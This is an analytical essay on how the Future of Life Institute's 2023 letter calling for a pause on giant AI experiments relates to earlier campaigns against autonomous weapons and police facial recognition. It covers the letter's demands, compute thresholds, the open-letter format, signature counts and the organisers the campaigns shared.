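# From campaigns against killer robots and facial recognition to the 2023 AI pause letter: what carried over

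## The pause letter and the campaigns that came before it

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in which researchers, company founders and public figures asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. FLI, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, had also been working since 2015 for a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Other activists had meanwhile won promises from technology companies: Google gave up a military contract in 2018, and Amazon stopped selling face matching to police in 2020. How much the pause letter owed to these earlier campaigns is hard to establish, because two campaigns can resemble each other for several unrelated reasons.

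### What FLI asked for

The letter's yardstick was GPT-4. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the model on 14 March 2023, as *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023) reported that day. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor scored around the bottom 10%. FLI dated its letter 22 March, eight days after the release. At least some of the text must come from that week, since the footnotes cite OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and a television interview of 16 March. The public launch came on 29 March, when Mila (2023), the Quebec AI institute founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, invited journalists to question Bengio and FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark.

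FLI wanted every AI laboratory to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all the key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

The conditions fit FLI's belief that the laboratories would like to slow down but feared losing ground to each other. A promise from one laboratory would then mean little, but a promise from all of them might hold if each could check it. FLI explained this two days after the launch in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023). It left open how anyone would do the checking, as Kahn (2023) pointed out at the time in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*.

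The signatories said they did not want to halt AI development in general, and they wanted research to turn towards making existing systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) added that products already on the market could stay there, and that the request concerned "a very small pool of actors". FLI doesn't seem to have discussed the gap between training and release. The pause applied to training, and a laboratory may finish the main training of a model long before selling it. OpenAI spent six months just adjusting GPT-4's behaviour. A company with a stronger model already trained could have used the whole pause to prepare it for release.

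The laboratories were supposed to use the pause to work with independent experts on shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would enforce. FLI said any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in a criminal trial. At the same time, developers were to help governments build new regulators, track highly capable systems and large concentrations of computing power, and set up watermarking, auditing and liability rules. Public money would go to safety research and to institutions for coping with economic and political disruption.

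Nobody was going to do all of that by September 2023, as the Future of Life Institute conceded in its answers. Its later policy brief, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), described a pause that would last until the protocols were in place. Six months was therefore the minimum. Read strictly, the demand was for a halt until a condition was met, and a laboratory that took "beyond a reasonable doubt" seriously might have waited for years.

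The organisers probably did not expect to get a pause. Six months after the letter, Tegmark said in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) that he had never expected an immediate pause, and that his main aim was to let people discuss slowing down without fear of looking like Luddites. Signatories seem to have felt much the same. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a set of interviews with some of them, found nobody who was strongly confident that a pause was realistic. It does not cover people who declined to sign.

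FLI said its own staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Stuart Russell (a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook), and the heads of several AI-focused organisations, whom it did not name. Everyone else, including the celebrities who made the headlines, first heard of the letter when FLI asked them to sign. The letter's ideas therefore came from FLI's staff and a few advisers, while signatures such as Elon Musk's show only who was willing to endorse the text.

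### Measuring "more powerful"

The letter asked laboratories to pause training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4", but FLI had not defined that phrase. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, made this complaint in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Her complaint was fair, because a laboratory cannot know exactly what a model will be able to do until it has trained it.

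In its answers, FLI proposed getting round this by measuring training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into producing a model. FLI said most researchers accepted it as a good proxy for a model's power. A pause could "for example" cover every training run above some threshold, though FLI gave no figure. The idea was already partly in the letter, which quotes an OpenAI statement that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit the growth of compute, and FLI commented there, "That point is now."

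In its April brief, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) explained why regulating compute would be practical. Training a model like GPT-4 took thousands of specialised chips running for months. Few organisations could afford that, and the chips came from a short supply chain. Officials can measure compute much more easily than talent, data or algorithms, and unlike a model's abilities, it is known before training starts. FLI therefore wanted governments to require a risk assessment before anyone could get access to large amounts of compute.

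The brief also includes an estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch that GPT-4's training used roughly 8 times as much compute as the next largest model's and 71 times as much as GPT-3's (about 700% and 7,000% more). Cottier had to estimate because OpenAI had not released the number, which is awkward for a rule that uses GPT-4 as its threshold, though I don't think this was a fatal problem in the spring of 2023.

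If the estimate was roughly right, no other known model came within a factor of eight, so even an imprecise threshold would have covered the next generation of systems without affecting anyone else.

Compute becomes a less reliable measure over time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes it as an imperfect proxy for risk, because some large models are harmless and some small ones are dangerous, and because better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability. If algorithms became twice as efficient, a developer could match GPT-4 with half the compute and stay well under a limit set at GPT-4's level. Such gains might be tolerable over six months, but over the open-ended halt that FLI's safety standard implied, regulators would have to keep lowering the limit.

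Governments took up the measure anyway, for milder purposes. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 as an example of official interest. Crossing the order's threshold of 10^26 operations triggered a duty to report, but not to stop. *Keep the Future Human*, a later proposal for hard limits on compute, notes that the order has since been rescinded.

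### The earlier campaigns, 2013 to 2023

The issue of the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* that announced the pause letter also reported on that month's UN talks on autonomous weapons and on new support for a treaty (Akhil, 2023).

The weapons entries below mostly follow *The story so far*, Stop Killer Robots' chronology of its own campaign. The facial recognition entries draw on statements by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2020) and its state affiliate, the ACLU of Washington (2021), and on Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* (2020).

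- **2013:** A coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London.
- **2013:** Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for a global moratorium on lethal autonomous robots.
- **2014:** States began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any one state can block a decision.
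- **July 2015:** AI researchers, with FLI's help, published an open letter seeking a ban on offensive autonomous weapons.
- **2018:** AI experts called for a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, which then denied any intention to develop such weapons.
- **2018:** Google decided to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, and pledged not to develop AI for weapons.
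- **2018:** FLI released a pledge whose signatories promised to take no part in making lethal autonomous weapons.
- **2018:** The ACLU revealed that Amazon was selling Rekognition, its face-matching service, to police.
- **June 2020:** IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition, and two days later Amazon halted police use of Rekognition for a year.
- **May 2021:** Amazon extended its halt indefinitely.
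- **2021:** The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights urged a halt to selling or using AI that endangers those rights, to last until protective laws exist.
- **December 2021:** A handful of states, the US and Russia among them, blocked a mandate for regulating autonomous weapons at the CCW's review conference.
- **February 2023:** Thirty-three Latin American and Caribbean states called for urgent negotiation of a treaty on autonomy in weapons.
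- **March 2023:** FLI published the pause letter.

By 2023, several companies had made concessions, but nine years of talks between states on autonomous weapons had produced no treaty. In the pause letter, FLI asked companies to act first and governments to step in if they didn't.

### Narrow and general restraint

Nearly everything on that list is a narrow restraint, meaning a limit on one use of AI or one class of customer. Amazon's halt is a clear example. In *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, Amazon barred only the police. Organisations that used the service to find trafficking victims and missing children kept their access. Amazon said it hoped the year would give Congress time to write rules.

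The pause letter called for general restraint, a limit on developing more capable AI systems whatever people use them for. Both the letter and Amazon's announcement included a fixed minimum period, a list of exemptions and a hope that lawmakers would use the time, but the burdens were very different. Amazon could act alone, gave up one group of buyers, and could presumably check its compliance by looking at its customer list. A laboratory that followed FLI's request would have given up selling its next product to anyone, including hospitals, and would have needed some assurance that its rivals were doing the same.

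FLI's people denied wanting something sweeping. Russell complains in the World Economic Forum video *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About* that some people misread the letter as a ban on AI research. Tegmark told Albergotti that "We didn't call for a pause on everything." They were right, and the pause would have affected only a small number of laboratories. But the limit did not depend on intended use, so a training run above the threshold would have had to stop whether its owner was planning a tutor or a propaganda machine.

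The UN High Commissioner's 2021 call, by contrast, covered a wide range of technologies but still counts as narrow restraint, because it defined them by the harm they do to human rights and concerned their sale and use.

### Three kinds of continuity

An earlier campaign could have passed on people and money, methods, or arguments to the pause letter. The evidence for shared people or money is that the same organisers, advisers, signatories or donors were involved in both. The methods could include the open letter, the staff protest, the voluntary company moratorium or the coalition for a treaty. The arguments could include the precedents that campaigners cite to show that restraint has worked before.

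Two campaigns can share people and a method without citing the same precedents, as FLI's two letters did. *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) records that Russell announced the weapons letter, which FLI had helped to organise, and eight years later Russell was advising FLI on the pause. The *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) appealed to treaties against chemical and biological weapons, whereas the pause letter's footnote on precedents lists human cloning and other biological research and practices, but no weapons treaty.

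Amazon's halt, by contrast, resembles the pause letter in form, as a temporary stop meant to give legislators time to act, but it followed a campaign led by the ACLU rather than FLI.

Even real similarities between the campaigns may not show that one influenced another. Few prominent AI professors are willing to sign public letters, so some names would recur even if the causes were unrelated. Temporary halts are also an old tactic, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) could have taken the idea from almost anywhere. Stronger evidence would be the organisers naming an earlier campaign as their model. When FLI addressed whether the pause had a precedent, its example was a 1975 conference of biologists. It mentioned its work on autonomous weapons on the same page, but as evidence that it cared about the harms AI was already causing.

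## The 2015 autonomous weapons letter and the open-letter format

NPR (2015) reported that the idea for the 2015 weapons letter came from Stuart Russell. Russell had joined the debate in February 2013, when Human Rights Watch emailed asking him to support a new campaign against killer robots. He suggested that computer scientists start with a code of conduct against designing algorithms that can decide to kill people. In April 2015 he spoke as an AI expert to the states meeting in Geneva under the CCW. He tried to convince them that small autonomous weapons would become cheap weapons of mass destruction and make every country less safe, including the ones that built them first. He recalls in Issues in Science and Technology's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that the talk made him popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans and the British.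 The AI researchers who wanted a treaty decided that presentations were not enough, and they released an open letter three months later.

Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI professor from Australia, announced the letter on 28 July 2015 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Buenos Aires. Russell was one of its main authors, and Walsh dealt with the press. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had a supporting role: it hosted the letter, verified the signatures and managed the list. In 2023, FLI's own staff wrote the pause letter.

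### What the researchers argued

The weapons letter has four paragraphs and no footnotes. Its definition of an autonomous weapon covers an armed quadcopter that searches for people matching set criteria, but not a cruise missile, or a drone whose targets a person picks. From there the signatories argued as follows:

1. Autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades". AI researchers had special authority on this point. Russell says that arms control groups and twenty Nobel Peace Prize winners were then talking of 20 to 30 years, while his colleagues in robotics told him "18 months, tops".
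2. Some people expect such weapons to spare soldiers' lives, and others fear that they would make it easier to go to war. The signatories mentioned both views and didn't choose between them. They cared more about whether to start an arms race, which they thought "virtually inevitable" once any major military power pushed ahead.
3. Unlike nuclear weapons, these would need no expensive or scarce materials, so every major power could mass-produce them. Sooner or later terrorists, dictators and warlords would get hold of them too.
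4. Most AI researchers had no interest in building weapons and did not want others to "tarnish their field" by doing so. A public backlash against AI could cost society its benefits.

The letter ends with a call for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Richard Moyes of the disarmament group Article 36 had coined the phrase "meaningful human control", according to the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018). The letter doesn't include a practical definition of the phrase or a specific limit on autonomy. Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015) that the imprecision was deliberate because it left room for the bargaining at the end of any diplomatic negotiation. But Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who has compared past weapons bans, told FLI that a clear line between what is and isn't allowed seems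 crucial to whether a ban works.

Diplomats could spend years defining an autonomous weapon before any ban took effect. FLI wanted laboratories to stop immediately, so it had less excuse for leaving "more powerful than GPT-4" undefined in the pause letter.

In 2023 FLI kept the argument about racing, writing that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race", but dropped the one about a backlash. The researchers in 2015 had feared autonomous weapons partly because the materials were cheap, which would also have made a ban hard to police. Giant training runs, by contrast, were expensive, so FLI could hope that the agreement of a few laboratories would be enough.

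### The open letter as a procedure

The organisers of both letters worked in roughly the same way. They wrote a short text, privately gathered signatures from well-known people, published when journalists were likely to be interested, and then let anyone sign.

The pause letter is longer than the 2015 letter, with seven paragraphs and five footnotes. Russell and his co-authors cited nobody in 2015, but the pause letter's citations drew an objection. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that Emily Bender, a linguist whose co-authored paper is cited first, complained that FLI had misused her research. She said the harms she had written about, such as the concentration of power in human hands, had never been about "too powerful AI".

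More than 1,500 researchers had signed the weapons letter by 27 July 2015, the day before the announcement, so the organisers must have gathered those names beforehand. According to *Why They're Worried*, FLI personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry weeks before publishing the 2023 pause letter. FLI also put that letter under a press embargo.

The 2015 organisers launched their letter at IJCAI, which gave them an audience of AI researchers as well as journalists. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) pointed out that the timing also suited the talks in Geneva, which states were to decide on 13 November whether to continue. FLI did not tie the 2023 pause letter to a conference or diplomatic meeting, but GPT-4 was already in the news.

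Open signing caused serious problems for the 2023 letter. Someone shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended, and people began adding false names. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Bill Gates appeared near the top of the list. FLI's vice-president, Anthony Aguirre, told the journalist Brandon Gorrell that the two signatures were fake and that FLI had tightened its vetting. Gorrell's *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reports that Altman's name reappeared after the launch, followed by that of the rapper Ja Rule. Vice reports that pranksters also impersonated Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist.

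Altman's name was the most misleading of these, since it implied that the head of OpenAI wanted his own company to stop. Vice found that nobody from OpenAI had signed. Some people in the field told Gorrell they didn't trust any of the list. FLI responded by freezing the public list at just over 1,100 names while it kept collecting signatures in the background. It said it had directly verified the names near the top.

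The Future of Life Institute now calls a signature "verified" if its staff have been in direct contact with the person, or if the person has publicly declared that they signed. Every other published name has still gone through an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a staff review. An open form can't do much better than this, and the damage in 2023 came from publishing names before they had been checked.

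### FLI's letters from 2015 to 2026

Open letters are a habit at FLI. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters*, an index page, includes others on nuclear weapons and on AI's effects on the economy. The table covers the main documents on weapons and advanced AI, with launch dates and the latest totals on FLI's sites. (FLI's pages sometimes carry a different date, such as 9 February 2016 for the weapons letter.)

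| Launch | Document | Who should act | What they should do | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Research priorities letter | AI researchers | Study how to gain AI's benefits and avoid its pitfalls | 11,251 |
| July 2015 | Autonomous weapons letter | States | Ban offensive autonomous weapons | 34,378 |
| 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | AI researchers and developers | Follow shared principles, including on weapons and advanced AI | 5,720 |
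| August 2017 | Company founders' letter | States in the CCW | Prevent an arms race and protect civilians | 110 |
| July 2018 | Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge | The signers, and governments | Signers take no part in such weapons; governments pass laws against them | 5,218 |
| March 2023 | Pause letter | AI laboratories, or failing that governments | Stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months | 31,810 |
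| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Nobody by name | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold | 134,015 |
| March 2026 | Pro-Human AI Declaration | Companies and lawmakers | Keep AI under human control, protect children, make companies liable | 908 people, 313 organisations |

The first letter was about research and did not call for anyone to stop anything. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking supported it, as they would the weapons letter six months later.

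The Asilomar AI Principles came out of FLI's 2017 Beneficial AI conference and cover both of FLI's causes. One clause is against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. Another is that people should manage advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources". FLI quoted the second clause at the start of the pause letter and complained that nobody was living up to it, but didn't mention the weapons clause or the weapons letter. The pause letter's wording therefore draws on what FLI had written about advanced AI and is at most indirectly related to the weapons campaign.

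Walsh was a key organiser of the founders' letter of August 2017, which IEEE Spectrum described as a follow-up to the 2015 letter with a new focus on industry. The Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017), a press release from Walsh's university, gives the number of signatories as 116, from 26 countries, though FLI's counter shows 110. The release presents the letter as a call for a ban, but the word "ban" does not appear in the text, the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017). The founders offered technical advice, asked states to work hard at preventing an arms race, and regretted that a meeting that month had been cancelled because some states hadn't paid their UN contributions. Executives may have found this easier to sign than a demand for prohibition, although several of them, including DeepMind's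 Demis Hassabis, had already signed one in 2015.

After the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a single sentence of 30 words. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. They want the prohibition to last until there is both broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and "strong public buy-in". FLI dropped the pause letter's six-month minimum and GPT-4 threshold, the two details that critics had found easiest to attack.

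*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles, on matters from chatbots' effects on children to criminal penalties for executives. One is the prohibition on superintelligence. Another is headed "Meaningful Human Control", a phrase the 2015 letter used in its closing demand to set a limit on weapons. In the declaration, it means that people should be able to understand and override AI systems of any sort. The phrase clearly moved from the weapons debate into the general AI debate, but it did so three years after the pause letter, which does not contain it.

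FLI also changed who could sign. It invited organisations and "prominent individuals" to endorse the declaration, and offered everyone else a mailing list. It planned to spend up to $8 million on advertising to the wider public, starting in five states (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

### Promising and asking

Unlike the letters' signers, those who signed the 2018 pledge made promises about their own conduct. Russell told Communications of the ACM in 2015 that the weapons letter committed signers only to supporting a ban. He said a person could, in theory, consistently argue for a treaty while working on AI weapons, for instance to defend their country against those of a larger enemy.

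Signers of the pledge gave up that option. They would "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of lethal autonomous weapons, and Fortune (2018) quotes their reason, which was that the laws they wanted did not yet exist. More than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed by the launch on 18 July, according to Conn (2018), in *About the LAWS Pledge*. Two weeks later FLI counted over 220 organisations and 2,800 individuals. Tegmark was pleased to see AI leaders "shifting from talk to action". (Earlier that year, researchers had used a boycott to put pressure on KAIST, the South Korean university, which also meant doing something themselves.)

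The pledge required more of some signers than of others. A university or professional society that had never planned to build weapons gave up very little. Google DeepMind potentially gave up more, since armed forces could well want what it makes. FLI set up no inspections, so outsiders had to take each signer's word. The pledge also allowed drones under human control and systems that only defend against other weapons. Still, a signer who violated it would have broken a public promise, while a signer of the 2015 letter could have gone to work for an arms manufacturer without breaking any.

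FLI could not simply repeat this in 2023. Most of the people who signed the pause letter did not train large models, so they had nothing to pause. The few who ran AI companies would have been promising to fall behind their competitors. Each laboratory could have promised to pause if all the others did, which might have solved that problem. The letter contains no such promise for them to sign, which is a little surprising because FLI's theory was that laboratories wanted to slow down but couldn't do so alone. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI and signed the letter, tweeted afterwards that he didn't think a six-month pause was the best idea.

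*Measuring the Machine* (2026) summarizes objections to the AI risk letters of 2023, including the complaint that some leading signatories were executives who had the power to pause and didn't use it. This complaint applies better to the Center for AI Safety's statement than to the pause letter. The Center, a non-profit, published a single sentence in May 2023 saying that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and Altman did sign that.

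### Counting signatures

According to FLI's counters, the pause letter has slightly fewer signatures than the weapons letter, despite its publicity. Other sources give very different totals.

On 29 July 2015, Tegmark reported that more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 others had signed the letter. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted 3,037 researchers and over 17,000 others on 15 January 2016, and Russell later gave 4,667 and nearly 27,000. These counts are fairly consistent, with about six other signatories for every researcher each time. Counting researchers separately was useful because the signatories argued, in part, that AI researchers themselves didn't want to build these weapons.

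Signatory counts for the pause letter are less consistent. Kahn reported more than 1,100 on 29 March 2023, and Reuters more than 1,800 two days later. In answers also dated 31 March, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) claimed over 1,800 CEOs and over 1,500 professors, which is well over 1,800 people unless nearly all the professors were also CEOs. FLI kept updating that page, so the figures may have been added later. Vice, apparently writing in the same week, reported more than 30,000. By June, *Why They're Worried* put the total at over 50,000, reached in less than two months.

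The most likely explanation is that 50,000 is roughly how many signatures people submitted and about 31,800 is how many FLI accepted. From the first day, FLI collected signatures that it did not display. The submitted total would include duplicates, jokes and names still waiting to be checked, so it would be much higher than the published total. FLI doesn't seem to have confirmed this explanation.

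Even the lower signature count has varied. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) index showed 31,810 before the superintelligence statement existed. A February 2026 copy of FLI's page, preserved by Longterm Wiki, shows 33,705, but after March 2026 FLI was showing 31,810 again. Because the total returned to exactly the same number, the drop looks more like a website fault than like people withdrawing their names.

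Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) reported that the superintelligence statement had more than 800 signatures at its launch on 22 October 2025. It had passed 15,000 by that evening, Akhil noted in FLI's newsletter. A later total of 71,390 included 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. In *Statement on Superintelligence*, plex (2025) suspected that Ekō checked its signatures less strictly. The 134,015 in the table is therefore not quite comparable with the other totals.

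Signing an open letter does not always mean agreeing with it. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi told the interviewers for *Why They're Worried* that he signed the pause letter although he "disagreed with almost every line".

### What open letters achieve

Neither letter achieved what its signatories asked for. States have not banned autonomous weapons, and no pause followed the 2023 letter. Axios wrote that laboratories had largely ignored the 2023 letter, and The Decoder reported that it had no effect on the industry's pace.

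The 2015 letter brought some smaller gains. Newspapers around the world covered it, and Russell recalls that even the *Financial Times* came out for a ban. The signatures were also useful in Geneva, where someone read a statement to the CCW meeting on the signatories' behalf in August 2018. The states moved to formal discussions in December 2016, but they had been meeting informally since 2014 and might have taken that step without the letter.

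Russell came to doubt the value of restating his position more energetically. He writes that this doesn't help when opponents have all the power. In late 2019 he joined a small group at Tegmark's house, including supporters of autonomous weapons, to discuss a compromise under which states would ban only small weapons aimed at people.

FLI said UNESCO had used the 2023 letter to press governments for faster progress on AI ethics. Many signatories had only wanted to draw attention to the risks, and the letter did that. An open letter from FLI did not guarantee attention, however. Five months earlier, FLI had published one against nuclear escalation over Ukraine, and its counter shows 998 signatures.

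Some critics objected to the attention the pause letter received. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, called the letter "essentially misdirection" because it drew people towards hypothetical harms and away from existing ones. She also thought its proposal was vague and ineffective. The misdirection objection differs somewhat from the charge that open letters are symbolic. If the pause letter diverted public debate, it had an effect, and the disagreement is about whether that effect was good.

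Signatures are poor evidence of public opinion because signers select themselves. Polls have partly made up for that. *Measuring the Machine* cites a survey by the research group Rethink in which 59% of 2,407 American respondents supported a pause. FLI released its own poll with the 2025 statement, and Axios reported that 64% of the 2,000 adults surveyed wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI. A comment under plex's post instead describes the 64% as those who thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, which is a weaker commitment for anyone who expects that proof soon.

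Powerful people have found it easiest to sign when the text required little of them. Altman complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Two months later he signed the Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement. It was hardly more nuanced, as Fortune (2023) observed, but it didn't require OpenAI to stop anything.

According to TheZvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 about being able to control the pace of AI development, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. FLI had far less support inside the laboratories in 2023. But Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one later.

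## The organisers, signatories and donors the two causes shared

The same few people organised FLI's campaigns on autonomous weapons and on advanced AI. They include FLI's founders and Stuart Russell, who was a main author of the 2015 weapons letter and advised FLI on the pause letter. There was much less overlap outside this group. Of 63 well-known people who signed the weapons letter, only 12 appear on early lists of the pause letter's signatories.

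### Stuart Russell's two campaigns

Russell knew more about arms control than most AI researchers. In his 2022 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, he writes that he had worked for over a decade on verification for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and belonged to a regional committee of Human Rights Watch. In February 2013, Human Rights Watch emailed him a warning that killer robots might shoot children playing with toy guns and would lack the compassion that sometimes restrains soldiers.

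The worry was that such weapons would kill civilians by mistake. International humanitarian law forbids attacks on civilians and weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, so a robot that can't tell a toy from a rifle might already be illegal. Russell accepts that this concern did a lot to get states talking under the CCW in 2014, but he came to think that emphasising it was a strategic mistake.

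Campaigners who object mainly to inaccurate targeting will have little argument left once the software becomes accurate. American and British delegates in Geneva argued that automatic target identification would make attacks more precise and so protect civilians. In 2015, Russell thought this was probably beyond AI, but by 2022 he noted that capabilities had advanced.

Russell also doubted the assumption, common in the debate about accuracy, that armies would use autonomous weapons much as they use remotely piloted drones. If more groups used them, more often and against different targets, civilian deaths could rise sharply even if each weapon was accurate.

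When he addressed the CCW meeting in April 2015, Russell therefore tried another argument. He doubted that appeals to morality would sway governments that distrusted each other's morals, so he appealed to their self-interest:

1. A weapon that needs no human operator can be tiny. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, could kill a person at close range.
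2. Factories could eventually make such weapons very cheaply, and a shipping container could hold a million of them.
3. Nobody has to supervise each weapon, so an attacker could launch them all at once. The number of deaths would then depend on how many weapons the attacker could afford.
4. The result would be a cheap weapon of mass destruction, which even the strongest states should not want to exist.

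Russell writes that an 80% success rate for the weapons is adequate by military standards, and that an army worried about failures could send three instead of one. If the failures are independent, at least one of the three will work more than 99% of the time.

Russell compares this with the history of biological weapons. A group of American scientists told President Johnson in 1966 that these weapons would become cheap and widespread, and President Nixon gave them up in 1969 because he had become convinced they would make the United States less secure. American diplomats reacted differently to autonomous weapons. Russell suspected that they, also out of self-interest, wanted to stay ahead of any enemy who built such weapons. His argument is most persuasive to a government that expects to lose its lead.

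Russell then tried to reach the public. Journalists kept illustrating stories about autonomous weapons with pictures from the *Terminator* films, which made the weapons look like science fiction and suggested that the danger was a conscious machine that hated people. In 2017 he made a short film, *Slaughterbots*, with the effects company Space Digital and money from FLI. In one storyline, the head of an arms company presents a tiny killer quadcopter to an audience. In the other, unknown attackers use such weapons against the US Congress and against students.

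*Slaughterbots* premiered at the CCW meeting of November 2017 and soon had millions of views. Many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the film's sales presentation was real, but the Russian ambassador angrily told him that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Earlier that year, a Turkish manufacturer had revealed the Kargu drone, and according to a UN report that Russell cites, Kargus hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. He points out that the victims were combatants who were attacked on purpose, so the worry about accidents did not apply.

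Russell's last approach was to negotiate. The group that met at Max Tegmark's house in Boston in late 2019 considered setting a minimum weight and explosive payload for autonomous weapons. Their model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding ammunition below 400 grams. Such a rule would prevent swarms of small weapons while letting the major powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft. Russell thought it was better than nothing, but he disliked conceding that machines may decide whom to kill, and he expected manufacturers to keep pushing against the size limit.

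During the same years, Russell was also working on how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves, the subject of his book *Human Compatible* (2019), which FLI cites in the pause letter. He argues that a machine pursuing a fixed objective can do great harm if its designers left out something people care about. An autonomous weapon presents nearly the opposite problem, because it may do exactly what its owner wants, and the danger lies in what the owner wants. Russell treated the two problems as separate and complained that the *Terminator* pictures confused them.

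Both campaigns appealed to self-interest. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute argued that nobody "wins" by developing powerful systems that may be uncontrollable. Russell had made a similar argument to diplomats, telling them that a country building cheap autonomous weapons would make itself less safe. His explanation of the pause was more modest. Sharma (2025) quotes him as saying that the technology was moving very fast and governments very slowly, so regulation needed time to catch up. Eight years of watching the CCW may have contributed to this view, though that is a guess.

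### FLI's founders and staff

Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Jaan Tallinn, Victoria Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark founded FLI in 2014, and all five signed the pause letter. At least four of them had also signed the weapons letter. A partial list of its signatories in Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* includes everyone except Krakovna.

Tegmark was the contact for administrative questions about the weapons letter, and The Guardian (2023) reported that he later organised the pause letter. Six months after the pause letter, he told the paper that technology executives had kept going because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". This was similar to the arms race between states that he and other scientists had warned of in 2015, but between companies.

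Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, also signed both letters and was FLI's executive director by 2023. His later writing is mostly about advanced AI. FLI summarises his study *Control Inversion* as an argument that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". This is close to Russell's argument in Geneva, since both men warn the competitors that winning would leave them worse off.

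Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, connects FLI with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, which he also helped to found. CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) names five of its people who signed the weapons letter: its co-founders Tallinn and Huw Price, and its advisers Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Russell. All except Hawking, who died in 2018, also signed the pause letter. So did CSER's director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who gave his reasons on BBC radio, according to CSER's *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Tallinn, Musk and Russell were also close to FLI, so CSER is only weak evidence of a second, independent link between the causes.

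Among FLI's employees, Emilia Javorsky, a physician who had led its advocacy against autonomous weapons, signed the pause letter as a director of FLI. Mark Brakel signed as its director of policy, a job that presumably covered both subjects. FLI continued its weapons campaign afterwards. In September 2026 it joined six governments and the Red Cross in sponsoring a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials called for treaty negotiations.

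### Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk

Bengio had supported limits on particular uses of AI for years before he supported a pause. He signed the weapons letter in 2015 and, as a founder of Element AI, the company founders' letter in 2017 (Stop Killer Robots, 2017). The World Economic Forum's *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for a ban on autonomous weapons* (2017) reported his warning at the time that turning AI into weapons could hurt the development of its good applications. In 2019 he signed a letter to Amazon about selling facial recognition to police.

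Bengio's earlier campaigning may have made him an obvious person for FLI to consult about the March 2023 letter, but he gives recent progress in AI as his reason for signing it. Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems* quotes him as saying that he probably wouldn't have signed such a letter a year earlier, but that AI had accelerated unexpectedly and his opinion had changed.

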